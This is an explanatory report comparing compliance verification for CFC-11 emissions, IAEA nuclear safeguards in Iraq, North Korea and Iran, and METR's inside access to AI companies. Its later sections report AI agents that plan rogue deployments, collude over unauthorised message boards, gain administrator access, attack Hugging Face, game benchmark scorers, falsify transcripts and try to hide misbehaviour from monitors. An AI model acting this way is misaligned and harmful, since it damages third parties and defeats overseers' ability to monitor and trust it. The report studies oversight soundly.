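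China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* The authorities carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. But the production they found was small compared with the emissions scientists had measured, and the Environmental Investigation Agency complained that the enforcement data did not match the extent of its own findings.

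The mismatch has several possible explanations. The larger producers may have shut down before the inspectors arrived, the inspectors may have missed them, or officials may have found more than they reported. Each would leave the same gas in the air, so an outsider would need factory purchase records, inspectors' notes or testimony from local officials to tell them apart. The Implementation Committee can't collect that evidence in China without an invitation.

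Whether the government knew matters more for blame than for compliance. Under the protocol, each country must keep production on its territory within its limits, so illegal production can put it in breach even if officials knew nothing about it. By 2021, a reporter could reasonably have written that China had very probably failed to comply with the production ban, while recording the government's knowledge as "not determinable".

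The parties' collective response was more diplomatic and named no country. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3*, they expressed serious concern, asked their scientific and technical panels for reports, and requested a review of how the treaty monitors and verifies compliance. They also asked every government to tell the Secretariat about any possible breach that might have contributed to the emissions, so they relied on governments to report what their earlier figures had left out.

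### The fall in emissions and the missing stations

Emissions then fell sharply. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) combined the NOAA readings with those of a second, independent network and corrected the estimates for changes in the winds. The table compares its global figures with estimates for eastern China based on the Gosan and Hateruma readings.

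| Period | Global emissions, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–18 (eastern China: 2014–17) | 69,000 ± 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The changes in global emissions from year to year are more certain than the totals for each year. Much of the uncertainty in the totals comes from the lifetime of CFC-11, and an error there would shift the estimates for all the years in the same direction. Montzka and colleagues could therefore put the drop from 2018 to 2019 at 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes. In 2019, CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa also no longer rose and fell with those of the other industrial chemicals. The drop in emissions came before the pandemic, so the economic slowdown of 2020 can't explain it.

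Montzka and colleagues think the fall in emissions probably resulted from stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. However, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 measurements suggest that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017–18, and the first paper reporting the emissions came out in May 2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped for reasons other than the discovery, though publicity and inspections could still have kept them from starting again.

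Eastern China accounted for 60% ± 30% of the global fall, so a substantial part may again have come from elsewhere. Scientists could not locate the rest of the earlier rise because monitoring stations were too few and unevenly spread. Remote sites can measure the global total fairly well because CFC-11 lasts long enough to mix throughout the atmosphere. But finding a regional source requires a station close enough to catch polluted air before it disperses, and many regions had none.

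A NOAA study published in March 2022 narrowed down the sources of the emissions. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's summary, Asia accounted for about 86% of the rise in global emissions between 2009–11 and 2016–18, and western and tropical Asia probably contributed significantly, in addition to eastern China. The finding still covers too large an area for any one government to have to answer for it.

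The parties are now paying for more stations. By July 2026, the fund that helps developing countries comply with the treaty had set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and another $1.8 million to operate three planned stations. Stations closer to the source could make the next violation much easier to locate, at least if the chemical escapes into the air and stays there.

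## Nuclear safeguards and the limits of inspecting what is declared

Scientists detected the extra CFC-11 without entering a factory. A distant sensor can pick up almost nothing from a few kilograms of plutonium in a sealed can, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programmes, sends inspectors into the buildings where governments keep nuclear material. The IAEA has much more access than most of the reporters described so far, but its inspectors mostly visit places that governments have told them about.

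Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each must also enter into a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in which it promises to declare all its nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, and to let the IAEA check the declaration. Every year the IAEA draws conclusions about the countries it inspects. It publishes a summary and keeps the detailed evaluations confidential.

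### How the IAEA reaches its conclusions

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that IAEA analysts use: what a government reports, what the IAEA collects itself, and other material such as news articles and information from other governments.

The government's part is largely bookkeeping. For each facility, the operator lists all the nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and records what arrives and leaves. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships out 350 kg. It should end the year with 450 kg. If a full count finds 447 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for":

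material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A small gap between a plant's records and its measured stock is normal, because scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the pipes. Analysts therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. This test is weak at very large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a first bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg even if nobody has taken any.

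Inspectors compare a facility's records with the nuclear material it holds. They count containers, weigh some of them and measure the radiation from the contents. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. Inspectors can tell from a seal whether somebody has opened a container, though the seal doesn't stop anybody from doing so. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can assume that the contents still match the last measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

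Inspectors also wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories. Uranium dust is very hard to clean up completely, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle, meaning its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a plant has declared enrichment up to 5% and the cloth picks up particles at 20%, the operator has to explain the difference.

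The IAEA has a database that gathers open sources (news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts) twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts confirm or discard each entry by hand, which may take them from five minutes to an hour a day, according to Krawec.

None of these methods is very strong alone, so analysts compare the results. An operator who wants to remove a can of plutonium undetected has to falsify the accounting records and defeat the seal, the camera and the instrument that would measure whatever is left in its place.

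Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. She considers a public database of open-source information about AI developers one of the most practical, because it doesn't require anyone's consent. She rates a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre as much less feasible for now, since it would need an authority that could demand one.

### Declared material and all material

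The IAEA can reach two favourable conclusions about a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The narrower one is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which means the IAEA found no sign that the government had diverted any of it to weapons or to an unknown use. This conclusion is mainly about whether the country's declaration is correct. The "broader conclusion" is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It also addresses whether the declaration is complete, because it means the IAEA found no sign of undeclared material either.

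To qualify for the broader conclusion, a country must have brought into force an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The IAEA must then have finished evaluating the country as a whole, which can take years. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of the 182 also had protocols. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137, including Morocco for the first time, and only the narrower one for 61 others. The 45 states with comprehensive agreements but no protocol could not qualify. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), again counted 75 states with the broader conclusion and 63 whose evaluation was still under way.

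For well over half of the states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA gives no assurance that the declaration is complete. The IAEA is not accusing these states of hiding nuclear material, and many of them have hardly any. The other eight of the 190 states have narrower arrangements. The five nuclear-armed members of the NPT offer the IAEA a choice of civilian facilities to inspect, while India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular sites or material.

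Even the broader conclusion is a judgement. Finding no sign of a hidden plant is good evidence only if the IAEA would probably have noticed one, and it can't calculate that probability the way it can for a room full of declared containers.

### How many items to check

Even at a declared site, inspectors often lack the time to measure everything carefully. Suppose a store holds N sealed cans, and the operator has replaced the contents of d of them with something harmless. An inspector picks n cans at random to measure. The inspector misses the fraud only if all d falsified cans are among the N − n unmeasured ones.

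For the first falsified can, the chance of this is (N − n)/N, which is the same as 1 − n/N. For the second it is slightly lower, (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), because the first has already taken one of the unmeasured places. If d is small compared with N, that correction makes little difference, so the chance of missing all of them is approximately

(1 − n/N)^d

Let β be the chance of missing all of them that the inspector is willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to β, taking the d-th root of both sides and solving for n gives

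n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose 10 of 100 cans are falsified and the inspector accepts a 10% chance of missing them all. Then β^(1/d) is 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.794, so n is 100 × 0.206, or 20.6, and the inspector measures 21 cans. The approximation gives a slightly larger sample than needed. The exact chance of missing all ten with 21 cans is about 8%, and 20 cans would have been just enough to stay within the 10% limit.

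The inspector doesn't know d but can work out the smallest value that would matter. If each can holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, someone who wants 8 kg has to empty ten. If each holds 4 kg, emptying two is enough, and the inspector has to measure 69 of the 100. If a single can holds the full 8 kg, the inspector has to measure 90.

A reporter checking an AI developer's test records could use the same formula, but it would save less work. A plutonium thief has to falsify many small items to get enough for a bomb, whereas a single untested model might be the dangerous one. With d equal to 1, the reporter would have to check 90 of 100 records for a 90% chance of finding it.

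The rule assumes that the inspector chooses cans at random, that the operator can't predict the choice or swap cans after it, and that a measurement always exposes a falsified can. An operator might instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans, which also adds up to 8 kg, and a quick radiation check could easily fail to detect that a tenth of a can's contents was missing. Inspectors therefore tend to check many items with a fast instrument and a few with a precise one.

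The most important assumption here is that N includes every can. The inspector draws the sample from the operator's list, so an unlisted can has no chance of selection, however large n is. If the government keeps ten more cans in an undeclared tunnel, measuring all 100 declared cans would not reveal them. The 90% chance of detection therefore applies only to fraud within the declared store, not to all the ways a government could cheat.

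### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They mostly checked the fuel for its research reactors. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they again found the fuel in place.

By then Iraq had spent years on a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, it had begun installing calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that enrich uranium, and it was building a similar plant at Ash Sharqat. Other teams worked on centrifuges and bomb design. Some of the research was done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors didn't enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

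The IAEA uncovered the programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site at Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July, Iraq admitted to the enrichment work, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents the agency's member states, found Iraq in non-compliance.

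The inspectors had been right about the reactor fuel, but even the declared site was not entirely in order. Iraq had separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, partly from fuel it had secretly irradiated in a declared reactor. The enrichment plants were a much larger violation, and counting reactor fuel more carefully would not have revealed them.

The IAEA could request a special inspection outside declared sites, but it had never used that right to look for an undeclared site and had little information about where to look. The rules also normally required a government to provide the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so Iraq could have legally built most of an enrichment plant without declaring it.

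Declared material was not completely safe either. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and use it in a bomb, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors would presumably have noticed the missing fuel at a later visit, but by then Iraq might already have finished the weapon. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995.

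### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and by then the IAEA was paying much more attention to whether declarations were complete. In its first declaration, North Korea stated that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a weapon, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon site in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors wiped particles from surfaces in the plant where the separation had taken place. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so a laboratory can date the separation from the ratio of the two. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the particles should have had roughly the same age. They had several different ages, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea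 had separated plutonium at least three times, beginning in 1989.

The declaration was therefore false, but the samples did not show whether it left out grams or kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA wanted to examine two sites near Yongbyon that American satellite photographs had helped to identify. They seemed to hold waste from the undeclared operations, and the waste would help the agency estimate the total. North Korea said the sites were military and had no connection to its nuclear programme, and it refused access.

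In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea announced the next month that it would leave the NPT, and in April the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, but a year later it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor in a way that destroyed most of the remaining evidence about past production. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

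With only the satellite photographs, outsiders would have had to trust an intelligence agency's interpretation, as readers of the State Department's report do. The IAEA's samples came from inside the plant, and North Korea had no convincing explanation for them. The samples also made the refusal look worse. Any government might turn inspectors away from a military site, but North Korea did so after they had caught it in a false declaration and asked for the evidence that could correct it.

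### What the Additional Protocol added

The Board made some changes without new treaties. In 1992 it called on governments to provide design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility, instead of 180 days before material arrived. It also reaffirmed the right to special inspections. Other changes needed each country's agreement, and in 1997 the Board approved a model text for them, the Additional Protocol.

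Under the protocol, a government declares its nuclear material and also describes every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its research on producing nuclear fuel, and factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. It also reports exports of such equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country.

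The protocol deals fairly directly with the problem at Tuwaitha, where Iraq would have had to describe the buildings that inspectors never entered. It would have helped less with Ash Sharqat, because a government that leaves a plant out of one declaration can leave it out of another. But the plant becomes harder to hide, because the government also has to hide the factory that makes the parts, the research behind them and the equipment it buys abroad. An omission about any of these might give inspectors a reason to visit.

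The protocol restricts inspectors' access. At a place the government hasn't declared, they can ask only to take samples, and a government that can't provide access may offer a nearby location or another way to answer the question. The government can also limit what inspectors see to protect commercial or security secrets. Sampling the air or water over a wide area, which might reveal a plant at an unknown location, needs separate approval from the Board. The protocol also gives the IAEA little power to investigate weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as computer modeling of a warhead.

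The Additional Protocol's greatest weakness is probably that governments can decline to sign it. A government with a secret programme has the most to lose by accepting, although refusing also attracts attention. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms voluntarily for two periods and stopped in February 2021, when it also stopped providing early design information. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) maintains that Iran had no right to stop providing the design information. It adds that the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material without the protocol.

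### Iran after the inspectors lost access

Iran reduced the IAEA's access in stages. Inspectors have not visited the workshops that make its centrifuges since February 2021, and Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and other monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it could not restore the knowledge it had lost as a result. In May 2025, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) that Iran had not credibly explained signs of undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations. He linked all three to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June.

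Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Until the attacks, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

Iran later let inspectors back into some sites. By February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. New American and Israeli attacks that month stopped inspections again. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and was never the main concern.

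The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the other 8 kg is an estimate. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as one significant quantity, and the 440.9 kg contains about ten. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, as Reuters (2025) reported, but by November 2026 the agency had not checked it for seventeen months.

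Satellite images help a little. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles might have been moving uranium or clearing rubble. The IAEA asked to go in and check, but Iran refused. The agency is even less sure about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June 2025. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

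In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. The agency could not verify the whereabouts of the 440.9 kg or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which published a Persian version of the report, rightly points out that this does not prove Iran diverted anything. The uranium could still be under rubble where Iran left it.

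The IAEA knows that Iran has refused access. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to account for its material and admit inspectors, and the agency's letters show what it asked for and when Iran refused. A reporter could therefore write "not determinable" on whether Iran diverted uranium and "not met" on its duty to report and give access. Separate findings avoid treating silence as proof of a bomb, without giving Iran a neutral result for blocking the inspection.

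Article 19 of the agreement lets the Board act if the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, even without proof that one has. The Board found in June 2025 and again in June 2026 that the IAEA could not verify this. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action there.

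An AI developer that voluntarily gives a reporter access might not break any commitment by withdrawing it later. But withdrawing it just when the questions became difficult would be a little more awkward if the developer knew that the reporter would publish the refusal.

Iran has a serious defence. Its ambassador told the Board that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and in November it cited continuing American threats to bomb its nuclear facilities (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). An accurate account of where the uranium is would also help anyone choosing targets. Iran fears leaks, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. Inspectors didn't order the attacks,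 but a government has less reason to cooperate with inspections if it expects to be bombed after they report.

This defence explains some refusals better than others. Iran has kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, which the 2025 attacks did not damage. For the new plant at Isfahan, the IAEA offered to start by examining the design at an office in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter a bombed site, but Iran did not arrange that either. Even if Iran had a good reason for every refusal, the IAEA would know no more about the uranium.

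On 18 November, Grossi repeated his proposal for a gradual return of inspectors, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). But inspectors could not simply resume where they stopped, because no seals or recordings cover the intervening months. If they went into the tunnels and found 400 kg of the 60% enriched uranium, the IAEA might never be able to establish whether the attacks had destroyed or scattered the other 40.9 kg or somebody had driven it away.

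## METR's reports based on access inside AI companies

METR, the research organisation that compared twelve safety frameworks, works inside an AI company only when the company invites it, on terms the two have negotiated. Unlike the IAEA, it has no treaty right to inspect. Even so, it has seen unreleased models and internal data that are unavailable to anyone working from the public record.

METR used to focus on testing individual models, usually around their release. In 2026 it also began to assess whole companies. A developer may use a model internally for months before launching it, or never launch it at all, so checks tied to launches can miss a lot. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argued that regularly assessing a company is a much more promising way to find out whether its models act against its wishes.

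### The Frontier Risk Report

The first of these assessments is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. METR wanted to know whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

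Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers or acts. The companies also answered a questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report from those facts, its own tests and public sources. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

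METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have made one that would survive a determined effort by the company to find it and shut it down. METR expected this limit to weaken considerably within months.

METR could test for itself how well the models handled long software projects. It relied more on the companies for information about how they monitored their agents, although one METR researcher had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. The report is therefore probably more reliable on what the agents could do than on how closely the other three companies monitored them.

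At the top of the report, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers who can't see the redacted evidence at least learn whether the conclusions depend on it. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims and that it did not flag these removals in the text.

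A more serious weakness is that any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew after reading its private report. Iran's refusals to admit inspectors, by contrast, are on record. METR offered silent exit to keep good relations with the companies, which may have been reasonable for a first attempt. If regular reports kept this rule, the company with the worst findings could withdraw without readers knowing. METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

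### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR also reviews reports in which Anthropic assesses its own models. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) read the argument along with non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

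METR criticized Anthropic's argument without claiming that the risk was high. A company can reach the right answer with a weak argument, and in an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR had agreed with the company's assessment. The criticism is reassuring about METR's independence, because METR depends on Anthropic for access and still published an unwelcome verdict.

Readers could not easily repeat the review. METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all of which Anthropic had only summarised in public. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

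The next risk report, from August 2026, shows more clearly what an outsider can learn from a company's private documents. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

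Anthropic's public statement was defensible because the company's best estimate was below two, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported. Nobody working only from public documents could have noticed this, because they couldn't see the private analysis. Several developers have promised to disclose the known risks of their models, and a reporter who can compare a developer's private analysis with its public one is well placed to check that promise.

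### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's longest visit to a company was to Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team there was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

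METR studied one company, down from four in the spring, and focused more narrowly on how much AI was speeding up AI development. This matters for safety because faster development may produce dangerous capabilities before a company has finished the safeguards it planned for them.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

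METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a much less reassuring redaction statement than the one in May. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Although METR had more access than in the spring, readers could check less of its reasoning.

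Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was causing the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger.

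This argument resembles the State Department's case for keeping intelligence secret, and it has some force. But the State Department withholds evidence about other governments, whereas Anthropic withheld evidence about itself and could have been tempted to remove something embarrassing along with the trade secrets. METR limited that danger by reading the unredacted evidence and describing what was missing, though readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

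### Commitments that METR's work helps to check

METR assesses risk rather than compliance. It starts from ways AI could cause a catastrophe, not from a list of promises, and it does not label commitments "met" or "not met". Its work still helps readers check some commitments, especially those that depend on how capable a model is.

Developers usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. METR gave a second opinion in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not believe the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

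METR could not settle the point with its own measurement. It tried to estimate the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or breaking the rules of the task. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR's agreement with OpenAI is useful evidence, but it is not fully independent.

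Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, from reading the autumn assessment and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, that the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A compliance reporter would need to establish whether the threshold covers all acceleration or only the part due to AI. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one, so a threshold of two would be crossed only if it covers all acceleration. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its standing under the policy within weeks, and readers can check whether it does.

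METR's publications also help check the Seoul commitment to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report let an outsider examine their internal models, and METR describes the terms. The publications largely do not cover other important promises. METR did not set out to establish whether each company tests every major model before release or runs a good programme against insider threats.

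### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages, and on 11 July hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face.

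Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did.

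OpenAI later revealed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June, agents also gained administrator access to an internal software repository. OpenAI's systems therefore held evidence of similar behaviour weeks before the attack, but that does not establish when anyone at the company first saw the evidence or whether they recognised what it meant.

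In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The agreement left out the subjects a compliance reporter would have wanted most: the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation.

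Within these limits, the investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to focus more on working out how to fool the benchmark's automated scorer than on stealing the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* notes that these findings expanded on OpenAI's earlier account of how the agents communicated.

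OpenAI itself added one of the seven questions, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was informative, even though the question could have been a way to shift the blame. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended method, and agents given impossible tasks were especially likely to look for ways to cheat.

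OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators later received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. To check whether important agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

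This worked because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, much as Chinese and American customs officers each recorded the same soybeans. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI's own agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

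The investigators also had more evidence than they could cover in time without AI. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, extended from a planned two, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had lied. Using another developer's model would have avoided having a participant in the attack help investigate it, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor.

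### Whether company answers would have revealed the breach

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairly direct test. METR published it on 26 June, the day agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's repository. For the evaluation, OpenAI had updated its answers to key parts of the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire and told METR about internal incidents. In some of these, a model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

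METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because this suggested it would also catch more serious ones. About two weeks later the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to connect them to the attack. METR's inference looks generous in hindsight, though METR was writing about catastrophic forms of misalignment and warned that an ordinary evaluation before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring. Finding that out would take deep access to internal systems.

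A periodic report based on company answers would therefore probably have missed the breach. The spring assessment ended in March, before the message boards that OpenAI has described, and METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026. Even with better timing, OpenAI could have answered every question honestly and still left the behaviour out if it did not know what its agents were doing. If somebody there did know about the boards used in training, a question about unauthorised communication between agents might have revealed them before July. The investigation's scope did not include whether anybody knew.

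Access to internal records would have helped only if someone had looked in the right place, and the repository's cache alone held about 20 million files and directories. Hugging Face could detect the attack because it was the target, just as monitoring stations could detect CFC-11 because it reached the air. If the agents had cheated only inside OpenAI, outsiders would have had no reason to ask about it.

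In a later edition, the reporter could still compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring in June with what happened in the July breach, and identify which answers had been wrong. That would help readers judge how much to rely on the next set of answers.

### Consent, confidentiality and review of the text

METR's independence from the companies is partly financial. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund it. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a lot. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, used about $400,000 of credits in six days.

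The companies' power over METR comes mainly from controlling access and confidential information. The terms differed considerably between its four main pieces of work with companies in 2026:

| Work | What METR could examine | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models, questionnaire answers and other non-public information | Which of its non-public facts appeared, and whether to leave silently |
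| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI | The model, its chains of thought and selected internal information | Review and approval of the post |
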